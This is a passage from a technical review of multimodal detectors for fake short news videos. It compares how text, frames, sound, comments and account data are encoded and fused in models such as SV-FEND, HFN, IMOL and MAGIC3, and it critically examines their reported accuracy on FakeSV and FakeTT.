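CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, makes that comparison possible. It learned from pictures paired with captions and gives a picture and a fitting caption similar embeddings, so a program can calculate how well a title matches the footage. DINOv2, an encoder from Meta, learned from pictures alone, so its embeddings are better for comparing pictures with each other than with words. Detectors from 2025 and 2026 have largely moved to encoders like these.

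Pictures now seem to matter more, which may be because encoders have improved. Adding frames to text raised HyperClaim's accuracy on FakeSV from 70.4% to 80.5%, whereas SV-FEND lost only 1.3 points without frames or clips. However, HyperClaim's text score started lower, so pictures had more room to improve it. Wang and colleagues also ran each variant of HyperClaim only once, on a test set of roughly 540 videos, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

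The type of fake in a corpus matters at least as much as the encoder. *From Cheap Fakes to Pure Synthesis* (Luo, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video generator, to make a second version of each FakeSV video that could still be downloaded. Each story's text therefore appears twice, once with the original footage and once with generated pictures. The paper's detector classifies each video as real, fake with existing footage, or fully generated.

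When Luo and colleagues blanked out the pictures, the detector was right 47.3% of the time. It was right 81.2% of the time with pictures but no text, and 84.8% with both. Text alone could not give more than 50% accuracy, because each text belongs to one generated video and one that is not generated. The detector had relied on the blanked-out inputs in training, so the test may exaggerate how much accuracy drops without them.

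From pictures alone, the detector identified generated videos with an F1 of 0.98, but it managed only 0.63 on real videos and 0.65 on fakes that reused existing footage. Adding the text raised these two scores to 0.71 and 0.70. Pictures can reveal that a generator made a video, at least when it is the generator used in training, but they are much less useful for detecting a false story attached to genuine footage.

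Which signal matters most also depends on the corpus for posts that combine text and a still image. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) tested many combinations of encoders and classifiers on several corpora of such posts, and reports that removing the image reduced accuracy more than removing the text in 82% of comparisons. The gap was widest on MiRAGe-News, a corpus of AI-generated news, where accuracy fell by 26.6 points without images and by 8.5 without text. Text is the dominant signal in FakeSV because most of its fakes put false words on real footage, but images can matter more in a corpus of generated pictures.

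### Why sound adds so little

The soundtrack of a news video may contain speech, noises from the scene and added music. SV-FEND encodes it with VGGish, a Google network that represents what audio sounds like, such as speech, music or an engine, but does not recognise words. Qi and colleagues hoped that sound would reveal the speaker's emotion and the uploader's intent. They found that speech in fake videos leans more strongly towards particular emotions than speech in real ones, but a classifier that used emotional features of the sound reached only 60.6%, against 66.8% for VGGish. Emotion is weak evidence because a witness to a real explosion also sounds frightened.

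The more important reason is that the on-screen text often already contains the spoken words. Short videos on Douyin and Kuaishou usually show their main points as text, often as subtitles. Qi and colleagues found that annotators needed the on-screen text to judge 90% of the videos and an additional speech transcript for only 2%. The team tried speech recognition but left it out because it performed badly on dialects, quiet voices, background noise and songs with lyrics. When the on-screen text includes the spoken words, sound can add only tone, music and background noise.

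Many later systems, by contrast, convert speech to text, discard the recording and call the result "audio". In the FMNV paper, Wang and colleagues did this with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Removing the "audio" cut their detector's accuracy from 74.2% to 60.0%, a larger loss than removing the title (65.0%) or the frames (72.5%). They acknowledge that the transcript matters so much because it contains more language than the title. The result therefore measures the value of spoken words, not of voices or noises. HyperClaim also uses only a transcript, and adding it to the system's other text raised the score by 2.8 points. Luo and colleagues list the same choice as a limitation of their own detector, because a transcript drops any trace of an AI-generated voice.

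A few recent detectors do use the recording itself:

- Li, Chiam and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Learning for Fake News Detection in Short Videos*, encode sound with CLAP, which learned to match recordings with written descriptions much as CLIP matches pictures with captions. Adding sound to video and text raised macro-F1 from 77.8 to 79.9 on FakeTT. On VESV, their own corpus of 603 TikTok videos, it rose from 77.9 to 80.3.
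- Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos*, use ExHuBERT, a speech encoder specialised in emotion. One part of their detector measures how far sound and pictures drift apart over time. Without it, accuracy fell by about 1 point on FakeSV and by 6.3 on FakeTT.

Neither result is firm. Li and colleagues split their videos at random, so the same story could appear in both training and testing, and a familiar soundtrack might help a detector recognise a repost. Their VESV test sets hold only 102 videos each, and the gain there amounts to two or three videos. The same comparison shows a gain of nearly ten points on FakeTT for FANVM, a 2021 detector originally designed to use titles, comments and frames but not sound. The versions with and without sound therefore probably differ in some other way too. For SV-FEND, sound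 made no difference on FakeTT.

Tian and colleagues never removed sound entirely, so their figures cover only one use of it. The 6.3-point loss on FakeTT corresponds to about 19 of some 300 test videos. The detector lost slightly more, 6.6 points, when they removed a training step that adds random noise to the embeddings and isn't specific to sound. Results on this test set seem to shift by several points whatever the team changes. Overall, the evidence suggests that true acoustic features add perhaps two points on existing datasets, and possibly less.

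### Where sound should matter

Other tasks show that a recording can hold evidence that its transcript lacks. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that TikTok uses to find videos and live streams that break its rules. The paper compares a version that reads speech transcripts with one that receives the sound, with both given the same information about each post. The measure is PR-AUC, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about the share of violations in the data, which is 0.12 for sexual content and 0.08 for violence.

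On sexual content, real sound raised the score from 0.447 to 0.554. On violence it rose only from 0.559 to 0.580, and the margins of error for the two scores overlap widely. Ye and colleagues say that transcription loses tone, intensity and background noise, and that some risky words turn out to be harmless when heard in context. They warn that the comparison does not separate these effects from transcription errors. Much of the gain came from further training, since replacing the transcript with sound without changing the rest of the model gave only 0.488 on sexual content.

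Forgers of false news can also clone a politician's voice, dub gunfire over a peaceful march or replace a crowd's chants. Bystanders speaking the wrong language could expose old footage from another country. If a video has no on-screen text, its only words are in the speech and the title. FakeSV contains few cloned voices because its collection ends in early 2022, before convincing voice cloning became cheap.

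Tests give mixed results on how well current models handle manipulated audio. In *MADBench* (2026), which pairs faked speech and faked environmental sound with authentic pictures, audio was the most reliable direct evidence of manipulation, and adding the video gave no consistent benefit. By contrast, in *BabelFake* (2026), a multilingual collection of faked talking videos, detectors that used only sound did little better than guessing. Their average AUC, the chance that a random fake scores above a random real clip, was 52.0%, compared with 71.4% for pictures and 74.3% for both. Guessing would give 50%. Part of the difference probably comes from the material, because some *BabelFake* videos animate a face to match a genuine recording, so their sound contains no manipulation to detect.

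General-purpose AI models detect fakes poorly even when they receive the sound. *MOZAIC* (2026) tested five of them on clips in which the picture, the sound, both or neither might be fake. Removing the sound changed their accuracy by at most 3.5 points and improved it for three of the five. Qwen3-Omni, Alibaba's model for text, pictures and sound, judged audio correctly 51.8% of the time when it also had the video and 58.6% when it had only the sound. The pictures seem to have distracted it. Giving a detector the soundtrack therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector will use it.

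All these benchmarks test whether audio is authentic, not whether a news story is true. Many short videos use a synthetic narrator for convenience, and the report it reads can be accurate. An audio check is most useful when the claim depends on the recording, for example when a post offers a clip as proof that a minister said something.

### Comments and accounts

Comments can supply information that the video itself lacks. One video in the FakeSV dataset claimed to show COVID-19 patients jumping into the sea, and a commenter pointed out that the footage was several years old. In the dataset, 18% of fake videos drew doubting comments such as "Really?" and "Fake!", compared with 4% of real ones.

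Doubting comments are much more common on fake videos than on real ones, but a rule based on them would catch few fakes. Among 100 fake and 100 real videos, flagging every post with a doubting comment would catch 18 fakes and wrongly flag 4 real videos. Precision would be 82%, recall 18% and overall accuracy 57%.

SV-FEND does not look for particular phrases, as UCNet does. It encodes each comment with BERT and averages the embeddings, with more weight for comments that other viewers liked:

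$$x_C = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{l_j+1}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} l_i + k}\, c_j.$$

Here $c_j$ is the embedding of comment $j$, $l_j$ is its number of likes and $k$ is the number of comments. Three comments with 8, 1 and 0 likes get weights of 9/12, 2/12 and 1/12. A popular joke can therefore outweigh a comment from the one viewer who recognised the footage.

A bigger problem is that many videos have no comments. In FakeSV, only 68% of the fake videos and 75% of the real ones have any, although many had been online for months or years when the team collected them. The 64.3% accuracy for comments alone comes from a test that excluded videos without comments, so it overstates how well the method would work on all uploads. New videos start with no comments, and platforms most need to identify fakes in the first hours after upload.

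Some commenters may also have repeated a published correction, which would tell a detector that the video is fake. Among the 434 events in FakeSV with debunking videos, 39% had fake videos that appeared after a debunking video. Comments collected years later give a detector information that it would not have had on the first day. A fair test would use only the comments posted before a chosen time, such as one hour after upload.

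Account data are available immediately. Most uploaders of real videos in FakeSV have verified accounts, and most uploaders of fakes do not. Uploaders of fakes follow more accounts, but they publish fewer videos and have fewer followers and likes. Real videos get more likes overall, which fits their uploaders' larger audiences, but among uploaders with similar numbers of followers, fakes get more. A classifier given five measures (likes, number of comments, duration, the uploader's number of videos and the ratio of followers to accounts followed) reached 68.0%, more than sound or comments did.

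When Qi and colleagues removed the title, on-screen text, pictures and sound, SV-FEND still labelled 74.9% of videos correctly using only the comments and the uploader's account description. Comments alone had reached at most 64.3%, so most of this accuracy probably came from the description. Removing the description from the full detector lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 points, presumably because a video's style also indicates what kind of account posted it.

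*Mining the Social Fabric* uses more of the account page. Its detector writes each profile as a short text, with verification status first, then the self-description, then figures such as followers and likes. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, encodes the text, and a clustering program sorts uploaders with similar profiles into 24 groups. Without these groups, accuracy on FakeSV fell from 85.5% to 82.9% in the test by event. This drop measures only the value of the grouping, because the detector still had the individual profiles.

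Judging a post by its account can mislead. A bystander with a new, unverified account may post the first true footage of an accident, and a verified outlet may repeat a hoax. FakeSV makes account information look more reliable than it is, because its labelling rules excluded true stories that only bystanders reported.

Some corpora lack the data to test these signals. FakeTT has no comments or follower counts, so *Mining the Social Fabric* had to drop the comment input from SV-FEND to run it there. In the test by event, adding links between similar uploaders and related events raised SV-FEND's accuracy by 2.5 points on FakeTT and 6.2 points on FakeSV. FakeTT's more limited account data may explain part of the difference, but the corpus also has fewer than half as many events to link.

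## How the signals are joined in one model

Encoders turn each signal into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a detector then has to produce one verdict from all of them. Researchers call this step fusion. In their survey *Combating Online Misinformation Videos*, Bu, Sheng and colleagues (2023) found that most detectors combine the embeddings before producing any verdict, while others combine finished verdicts.

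### Averaging verdicts and concatenating embeddings

Late fusion uses a separate classifier for each signal, then combines their results by averaging the probabilities or taking a vote. If the text classifier gives a video a 0.9 probability of being fake, the picture classifier 0.6 and the sound classifier 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the label is "fake". Late fusion is easy to build, and it can handle a video without sound by averaging the other two probabilities.

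The simplest way to combine embeddings is concatenation, which joins their lists of numbers end to end. A text embedding of 768 and a sound embedding of 128 become one list of 896, and a classifier turns that list into a score. Most of the detectors in the survey do this.

Both methods have trouble when a clip and a title are each harmless but false together. For example, people shared a Moscow clip as the Brussels airport bombing. The footage was genuine, and the explosion in the title also happened. Suppose a training set contains four posts, which pair a Brussels or Moscow title with a Brussels or Moscow clip in every combination. The two matching posts are real and the two crossed posts are fake. Each title appears once in a real post and once in a fake one, so a classifier that uses only titles can do no better than give each post a 0.5 probability of being fake. The same is true of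 a classifier that uses only clips. Late fusion therefore gives all four posts 0.5, whatever weight each classifier has.

Concatenation followed by a single layer has the same problem, because its score is a sum of one number for the title and one for the clip:

$$s = t_{\text{title}} + v_{\text{clip}}.$$

With B for Brussels and M for Moscow, the scores of the two real posts add up to $(t_B+v_B)+(t_M+v_M)$, and those of the two fakes to $(t_B+v_M)+(t_M+v_B)$. These totals are equal, so no choice of values can put both fakes above a cut-off and both real posts below it. *Combating Health Misinformation in Social Media* (2022) gives a similar example, a photograph of shingles with the caption "Side effects of COVID-19 vaccine", which misleads through the link between picture and caption.

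Adding a non-linear layer after the concatenation removes this limit in principle, but the network must then learn from examples which titles fit which clips. A corpus of a few hundred stories contains few clips that appear under both a fitting and an unfitting title.

### Attention

The sum has no term that depends on the title and the clip together, but multiplying gives one. Suppose both encoders represent Brussels as (1,0) and Moscow as (0,1). The dot product, which multiplies two lists number by number and adds the results, is then 1 for both real posts, where the title and clip match, and 0 for both fakes.

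Attention uses dot products to let one signal weight the parts of another:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

$Q$ holds the queries, $K$ the keys and $V$ the values, and $d$ is the length of each query and key. The model computes $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the embeddings using learned matrices. In cross-attention, the queries come from one signal, such as the words of a title, and the keys and values come from another, such as the frames.

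For example, suppose a text query is (1,0) and two frames have keys (1,0) and (0,1), so that $d$ is 2. The dot products are 1 and 0, and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 0.71 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67 and 0.33. The output for this word is 0.67 times the first frame's value plus 0.33 times the second's. Training can change the matrices so that more of the weight goes to one frame. A query of (4,0), for instance, would give weights of 0.94 and 0.06. We divide by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products tend to grow with the length of the lists, and very large ones would put almost all the weight on a single frame.

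In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. A transformer layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds the result to the original embeddings.

Attention weights always add up to 1, which makes them a poor measure of agreement. If both frames in the example had the key (0,1), so that neither matched the query, each would still get a weight of 0.5, the same as if both matched perfectly. A Brussels title therefore still receives a blend of the Moscow frames, and later layers have to detect the mismatch from that blend. Some newer detectors calculate an explicit agreement score for this reason.

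### SV-FEND from input to verdict

SV-FEND, the detector that Qi and colleagues built for FakeSV, uses cross-attention twice and self-attention once:

1. Encoders produce the six inputs. The text, the sound and the still frames each remain a sequence, with one embedding per word, slice of sound or frame. The other three inputs are single lists: the average of the motion embeddings, the embedding of the account description, and the like-weighted average of the comments.
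2. A cross-attention layer joins text and sound in both directions. Words act as queries over the sound, and slices of sound act as queries over the words.
3. A second layer joins the sound-enriched text with the still frames in the same way.
4. SV-FEND averages the words, the slices of sound and the frames into one list each. With the other three inputs, this makes a sequence of six lists.
5. A self-attention layer lets each of the six draw on the others and produces one fused list, $x_m$.
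6. A last layer calculates $p = \text{softmax}(W x_m + b)$, the probabilities of real and fake. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss on these probabilities.

Qi and colleagues combine text and sound first because volume and tone can indicate which passages of speech are important. The text can then help pick out the important frames among the many in a video, and the frames can help pick out the important parts of the text.

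The order also determines which details can interact. Sound and frames affect each other only through the text until the final layer. The model combines comments with the frames only after step 1 has averaged the frames, so it cannot connect a comment that the footage is several years old to a particular frame. Averaging also loses detail because many videos alternate between the claimed action and brief background shots, so *CEVA* proposes reorganising the frames before fusion.

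On the five-fold split by event, SV-FEND reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for TikTec and 75.1% for FANVM, two detectors from 2021. When Qi and colleagues trained on the oldest 70% of videos and tested on the newest 15%, SV-FEND reached 81.1%, TikTec 74.5% and FANVM 78.3%. They attribute SV-FEND's higher score in the test by date to long-running hoaxes, which appear in both the older and the newer videos.

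SV-FEND also received more inputs than the other two models. In these tests, TikTec received no titles, comments or account descriptions, and FANVM received no on-screen text or sound. Part of SV-FEND's lead must therefore come from its inputs and not from its method of fusion. On the event split, BERT did better than TikTec and FANVM with text alone, so good text was more useful than their extra signals.

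### TikTec, where captions guide the reading of frames

*A Multimodal Misinformation Detector for COVID-19 Short Videos on TikTok* (2021) introduced TikTec, which was designed to find misleading content in heavily edited videos, where much of the picture is a distraction. TikTec uses the captions to find the parts of the picture that matter.

According to Bu and colleagues' survey, TikTec samples frames at even intervals and uses an object-detection network to mark regions in each one. It then combines the regions into one embedding per frame, guided by the caption's embedding. For the audio, it enriches the spoken words with MFCCs, a standard numerical summary of the frequencies in a sound. A co-attention layer, which runs cross-attention in both directions, then relates every frame to every spoken word.

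Text therefore acts earlier in TikTec than in SV-FEND, and on parts of a frame rather than whole frames. If a caption is about a vaccine, TikTec can give more weight to a syringe than to the poster behind it, whereas SV-FEND encodes each frame as a whole before the text has any influence. Using the caption this way could also make TikTec miss evidence. If a caption is about Brussels, the network may give little weight to a Russian sign in the corner of the frame, even though the sign would show that the video is fake.

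TikTec did worse than SV-FEND on general news, but its developers had designed it for health videos about one disease. *MultiTec* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer detector that keeps the focus on health and also models the order of a video's elements.

### Gates that weight whole signals

Attention assigns weights to words or frames. A gate assigns a weight to a whole signal, and computes it afresh for each video. For text and pictures, a simple gate is

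$$g = \sigma(w\cdot[x_T;x_V]+b), \qquad x = g\,x_T+(1-g)\,x_V,$$

where $[x_T;x_V]$ is the concatenated embedding and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the expression in brackets comes to 2, $g$ is 0.88 and the fused list consists mostly of text.

Weights that vary by video are useful because the most revealing signal differs between videos. Bu and colleagues give the example of an old accident video that someone reposts as a new accident, with music added. The mismatch between the pictures and the text shows that the post is misleading, and the music is irrelevant. For a leaked phone call, the sound may be the most important signal.

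HFN, the detector that Li and colleagues tested on FakeTT and their own VESV corpus, weights the pictures and sound separately for every eight-second segment of video. A small Decision Network computes the two weights from coarse features of 24 frames and the matching sound. HFN multiplies the embeddings by these weights, adds a time stamp, and applies cross-attention with pictures as queries and sound as keys and values. A recurrent network then processes the segments in order, and HFN adds the text after that.

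Li and colleagues replaced this module with simpler ones and left the rest of the detector as it was. The table gives macro-F1.

| How pictures and sound are joined | FakeTT | VESV |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| Addition | 75.3 | 71.7 |
| Cross-attention | 75.4 | 74.4 |
| HFN's attention with all gate weights set to 1 | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| HFN's attention with the gate | 79.9 | 80.3 |

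Cross-attention beat concatenation by 3.3 points on FakeTT and 1.0 point on VESV. Addition beat concatenation on FakeTT but lost to it on VESV. The gate made the largest difference on FakeTT, raising accuracy by 5.3 points, or about 18 of the 332 test videos. On VESV it raised accuracy by one point, or one of the 102 videos.

These are averages of three random splits, so the ranking might change on unfamiliar stories. The random split also makes HFN's reported lead of 2.1 points in macro-F1 over FakingRecipe on FakeTT less convincing. Li and colleagues took FakingRecipe's score from its original paper, and Tian and colleagues report almost the same score for a split by date, so HFN was probably tested on an easier split.

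In the detector RASR (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026), large language models write an analysis of each video's pictures, text and sound. RASR uses these analyses to enrich the embeddings, and also keeps a second version built from the original embeddings and their similarities to each other. A gate mixes the two versions, so the detector can fall back on the original embeddings when an analysis contains invented details.

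When the team replaced this module with concatenation, accuracy on FakeSV fell by less than it did when they removed the search for similar videos (2.1 points) or the written analyses (2.5 points), the two changes that lowered it most. They did not report how they divided the videos for this test. Overall, the choice of fusion method seems to change accuracy by a few points at most, which fits the survey's conclusion that no method is clearly superior.

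### Contrastive losses

Cross-entropy trains the network only through its verdicts. A contrastive loss works on the embeddings themselves, pulling chosen pairs together and pushing other pairs apart. Tian and colleagues use the common form

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(u_i,v_j)/\tau)}.$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ might be the text and picture embeddings of video $i$, and "sim" measures how similar two embeddings are. The temperature, $\tau$, controls how sensitive the loss is to small differences in similarity. Suppose that, in a batch of three videos, one title has a similarity of 0.8 with its own frames and 0.2 with the frames of each other video. At a temperature of 1, the fraction is 0.48 and the loss is 0.74, so training keeps pushing the similarities apart. At 0.1, the fraction is 0.995 and the loss is almost zero.

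Designers choose the pairs to suit the task. In Tian and colleagues' detector, a language model rewrites the same text in neutral, formal and sensational styles, and one contrastive loss pulls these versions together, which should make the embedding depend less on style. RASR uses hard negatives, meaning videos that closely resemble a given video but have the opposite label. A true report and a false rumour about the same flood would make such a pair, and the network must use something other than the topic to separate them.

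Training a model to match each video's text with its own pictures can make fakes harder to detect. If the loss covers fake videos too, it pulls the Brussels title towards the Moscow footage and weakens the mismatch that the detector relies on. Limiting the loss to real videos would avoid this.

### When a signal is missing

Fusion layers are built to take every input, but posts often lack one. In *IMOL*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) give expired links, blank text, corrupted sound and damaged files as examples. They made test versions of FakeSV and FakeTT by deleting text, images, sound or video at random, always leaving at least one of the four.

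The detector IMOL first replaces a missing embedding with zeros. It joins text with images and video with sound by cross-attention, then concatenates the results. A chain of small autoencoders then tries to fill in the missing information from what is left. A contrastive loss pulls each video towards the most similar one with the same label and away from similar ones with the opposite label. Finally, IMOL weights three vectors to reach its verdict: the completed video, an embedding of its topic (disaster, health, politics and so on), and a mixture of related topics.

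The published formula raises a doubt about the filling-in step, because its loss compares the autoencoders' output with a projection of the incomplete input, including the zeros. This loss does not train the network to match the real sound or picture that was deleted.

Zeng and colleagues tested by five-fold event split, with accuracy as follows.

| | FakeSV, nothing missing | FakeSV, 70% missing | FakeTT, nothing missing | FakeTT, 70% missing |
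|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTec | 76.3 | 69.6 | 77.1 | 73.1 |
| FANVM | 77.8 | 68.3 | 77.8 | 52.6 |
| SV-FEND | 78.2 | 76.1 | 80.9 | 77.7 |
| IMOL | 81.4 | 77.2 | 83.3 | 79.2 |

IMOL was the most accurate detector at every level of missing data, but its lead over SV-FEND shrank as more data went missing, from 3.2 points to 1.1 on FakeSV and from 2.5 to 1.5 on FakeTT. If its advantage came mainly from coping with missing signals, the lead should have grown. With 70% missing on FakeSV, IMOL was only 0.4 points ahead of MMVD, a 2024 detector designed to reduce bias.

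Topic information helped IMOL more than rebuilding the missing signals did. At the 70% missing-signal level, removing the filling-in step lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on FakeSV and 0.7 on FakeTT, while removing the topic information lowered it by 1.8 and 2.7 points. Topic may also explain why accuracy stayed so high. If the 70% counts all signals in the corpus, a video keeps on average only 1.2 of its four, and in Qi and colleagues' tests single signals other than text scored about 67% to 71%. Zeng and colleagues gave topic features to every detector they compared.

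When a signal is missing, HFN's gate should give more weight to whichever signal remains. On FakeTT, its macro-F1 was 79.9 with all inputs, 77.3 without text and 75.5 with pictures alone. Li and colleagues did not test it without pictures, and they acknowledge that performance falls when the video is unavailable. Random splits probably raise these scores too.

Deleting a signal can also change a post's correct label. Without its title, the Brussels post is a genuine video of an explosion in Moscow. Zeng and colleagues' tests still count it as fake, so a detector can score well by guessing from whatever tends to accompany fakes. *Decoupling and Regulating Modality Heads for Fake News Detection under Missing Modality* (2026) addresses this problem for posts with text and a still image. Its detector, HMDR, trains on complete posts with a single label each and is then tested on whether it changes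 its verdict when the false part is removed and only genuine content remains. Moderators need that ability when they have to say which part of a post is false.

### When one signal crowds out the others

Joint training can leave some signals almost unused, even when all are present, because of the size of the corrections each part of the network receives. Suppose a detector adds a text score $z_T$ and a picture score $z_V$ and turns the sum into a probability $p=\sigma(z_T+z_V)$ that a video is fake. For a fake video, the loss is $-\log p$, and its slope with respect to either score is $p-1$.

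Both scores start at 0, so $p$ is 0.5 and the slope is −0.5. If the text score quickly rises to 3, $p$ becomes 0.95 and the slope shrinks to about −0.05. The picture part of the network then receives corrections about a tenth as large, although it has learned nothing and its score is still 0.

The picture part can stop learning even if the text part has only memorised the wording of the training stories, because the text part's loss on those stories is then close to zero. On a new story the text part fails, and the picture part cannot make up for it.

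The results on FakeSV fit this account. The other signals add little to text there, yet SV-FEND still reached 75.4% without any text. However, overlap between the signals could also explain the small gain. A direct test would compare a classifier trained only on pictures with the picture part of the joint model. If the picture part did worse, joint training would have impaired its learning.

FANVM's fall to 52.6% on FakeTT in Zeng and colleagues' test also suggests that it relies heavily on one or two signals. SV-FEND held up much better on the same damaged videos, though it has no special mechanism for handling them. The gaps in Zeng and colleagues' training data may have helped it, since a network that often has to judge videos without text must learn from the other signals.

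Deleting signals at random during training is a common remedy for dominance. Another is to give each signal its own small classifier and its own loss alongside the joint one. In the example above, the picture classifier would still have a slope of −0.5 when the text score reached 3, so it would keep learning at full speed. Keeping the encoders fixed and training only the layers on top also helps, because a fixed text encoder cannot adapt to the wording of particular stories. Tian and colleagues fix all their encoders, and Li and colleagues fix HFN's picture and sound encoders, though fixing encoders also greatly reduces the computation needed for training.

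Gates may not fix the imbalance between signals, because a gate trained on the joint loss tends to favour the signal that already works best. The other signals then receive even smaller corrections. HFN's gate also cannot reduce the influence of text, because it weighs only pictures against sound.

DOCTOR, the detector in *Consistent and Invariant Generalization Learning for Short-video Misinformation Detection* (2025), aims to learn from each signal at the same pace. It maps the signals into a shared space and uses distillation, which trains one network, or part of one, to match the output of another. In the RASR paper's comparison on FakeSV, DOCTOR scored 84.9% and SV-FEND scored 80.9%. The gap can't be credited to distillation alone, because DOCTOR also adds noise to the embeddings and learns to remove it, using the other signals as a guide.

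## Looking for conflicts between signals and traces of editing

Concatenation, attention and gates don't specify how fake videos differ from real ones, so a detector has to learn this in training. Some detectors instead start from a theory about the difference. MAGIC3, by Tian and colleagues, scores how well a video's text, pictures and sound agree. FakingRecipe, by Bu and colleagues, models how the uploader chose the material and edited it. CEVA separates the frames that match a claim from those that show its surroundings.

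### Scoring agreement

Tian and colleagues want to catch conflicts such as subtitles about thousands protesting in Paris over footage of a small rally in another city, or tragic subtitles over cheerful music. They use "consistency" to mean a learned score for how well two signals fit together, and they note that it does not measure factual correctness.

MAGIC3 averages the embeddings of each signal into one list, then computes a score between 0 and 1 for each pair of signals. For text and pictures the formula is

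$$c_{TV}=\sigma(w\cdot[x_T;x_V]+b),$$

where training sets $w$ and $b$. Two more scores cover text with sound and pictures with sound, and a small network turns all three into one global score.

Text and pictures agreed well in real videos but poorly in fakes, which averaged 0.16 on FakeSV and 0.31 on FakeTT. Text and sound agreed better in fakes, which averaged 0.88 on FakeSV, compared with 0.50 for real videos. Pictures and sound scored the same in real and fake videos. Tian and colleagues think that forgers start with stolen or stock clips, whose pictures and background sound already match, and then add false subtitles and a voice-over that match each other but not the footage.

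The formula does not support that reading very well, because it adds one number for the text to one for the pictures. Like the simple sum in the Brussels and Moscow example, it cannot distinguish matching posts from mismatched ones. The score probably reflects whether the text and the pictures each resemble those of real videos. Other parts of MAGIC3 do compare words with frames through cross-attention, and a training term pulls the pairwise scores towards those results, but the formula itself still has this limit.

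A test with rewritten text raises the same doubt. MAGIC3 trains on three restyled versions of each text, which should state the same facts as the original. Across the four versions, the text-picture score, which runs from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of about 0.29 for fake videos on FakeSV and about 0.18 for real ones. A measure of factual agreement should hardly change when only the style does, but Tian and colleagues treat the larger variation as a sign of fakes.

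MAGIC3 also measures agreement for individual words and time steps. Each word's score is the largest attention weight it gives to any frame. A word that spreads its attention evenly over ten frames scores 0.1, and one that puts 90% on a single frame scores 0.9. A low score can point to a phrase with no clear counterpart in the pictures, but a high score shows only that the attention is concentrated. To check timing, MAGIC3 divides the sound and the pictures into the same number of steps and measures the distance between them at each step. A small network turns the mean, variance and maximum of these distances into a score. Dubbed or reordered footage should produce large distances.

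These measures help the detector. Removing the pairwise and global scores lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on FakeSV and 3.0 on FakeTT, and removing the word-level scores lowered it by 1.0 and 6.1 points, respectively.

The global score also tracks the label closely. Tian and colleagues sorted videos into five groups by global score. On FakeSV, 93% of the videos in the lowest group were fake, compared with 5% in the highest. On FakeTT, the shares were 83% and 7%. The researchers suggest that moderators could use the score as an explanation for why the detector flagged a video. However, the score's rank correlation with the detector's probability of "fake" was −0.91 on one corpus and −0.96 on the other, so it adds little to the verdict. It could also mislead a moderator into looking for a conflict that isn't there.

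### Sending uncertain videos to a larger model

MAGIC3 is more useful as a filter. It runs quickly on stored embeddings, so it can classify the easy cases and pass the rest to FakeSV-VLM. FakeSV-VLM is a large vision-language model (a pretrained model that takes pictures and text and outputs text), further trained for this task.

The router needs a measure of doubt. On FakeSV it uses entropy,

$$u=-\left[p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)\right],$$

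where $p$ is MAGIC3's probability that the video is fake. Entropy is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.20 at 0.95. On FakeTT the router uses a difficulty score,

$$d = u+(1-c_{\text{global}})+(1-\max(p,1-p)),$$

after rescaling the terms to a common range. A video is difficult if the verdict is uncertain, the global consistency is low and the winning label has a low probability. Tian and colleagues set the cut-off on a separate validation set so that about a quarter of the videos go to the larger model.

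On a split by date, the pair of models did slightly better than the large model alone:

| Accuracy (%) | FakeSV | FakeTT |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC3 alone | 86.71 | 84.95 |
| FakeSV-VLM alone | 89.60 | 88.90 |
| MAGIC3, with a quarter of videos sent to FakeSV-VLM | 90.93 | 89.52 |

The lead over FakeSV-VLM is about seven videos on FakeSV and two on FakeTT, so the safer conclusion is that routing does not reduce accuracy. The paper also reports 18 to 27 times the throughput of FakeSV-VLM, but this cannot be right for the whole stream. FakeSV-VLM still has to process a quarter of the videos, which limits the gain to a factor of four. On FakeTT, MAGIC3 handles about 694 videos a second and FakeSV-VLM about 30. For 1,000 videos, MAGIC3 needs 1.4 seconds and FakeSV-VLM needs 8.3 seconds for the 251 it receives, a total of 9.7 seconds. FakeSV-VLM alone would need 33 seconds, so the pair is about 3.4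 times as fast. The saving is still worthwhile, although the figure for MAGIC3 leaves out the time for decoding videos and computing embeddings.

### How the video was made

Bu and colleagues start from the premise that people who invent a story usually have no first-hand footage of it and often lack professional editing skills. In one of their examples, a fake video about residents hanging out national flags during the COVID-19 pandemic, they infer that the creator collected old clips from the internet, joined them with simple cuts, laid text over them and added a stirring song.

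They looked for traces of this process in FakeSV and FakeTT and found four:

- Fakes use more emotional audio, though the difference is slight on FakeTT.
- The pictures in fakes fit the text less well, according to CLIP embeddings.
- On-screen text in fakes has fewer colours.
- Text in fakes changes less over time. Real news videos show phrases for shorter and more varied periods.

FakingRecipe has one module for the choice of material and one for the editing. The first module has a sentiment part and a meaning part. The sentiment part combines emotional features of the sound and the text. The meaning part encodes text and frames with CLIP and joins them by cross-attention in both directions. Each part produces an embedding, and the module turns the two embeddings into a score for "real" and a score for "fake".

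The editing module also has two parts. For layout, it picks the frame with the largest area of text, finds the text boxes, and uses attention to focus on them. For timing, it splits the video into shots and the on-screen text into phrases. It then adds each segment's position and duration to its embedding, both in seconds and as a share of the whole video. Self-attention over the segments gives an embedding of the video's rhythm.

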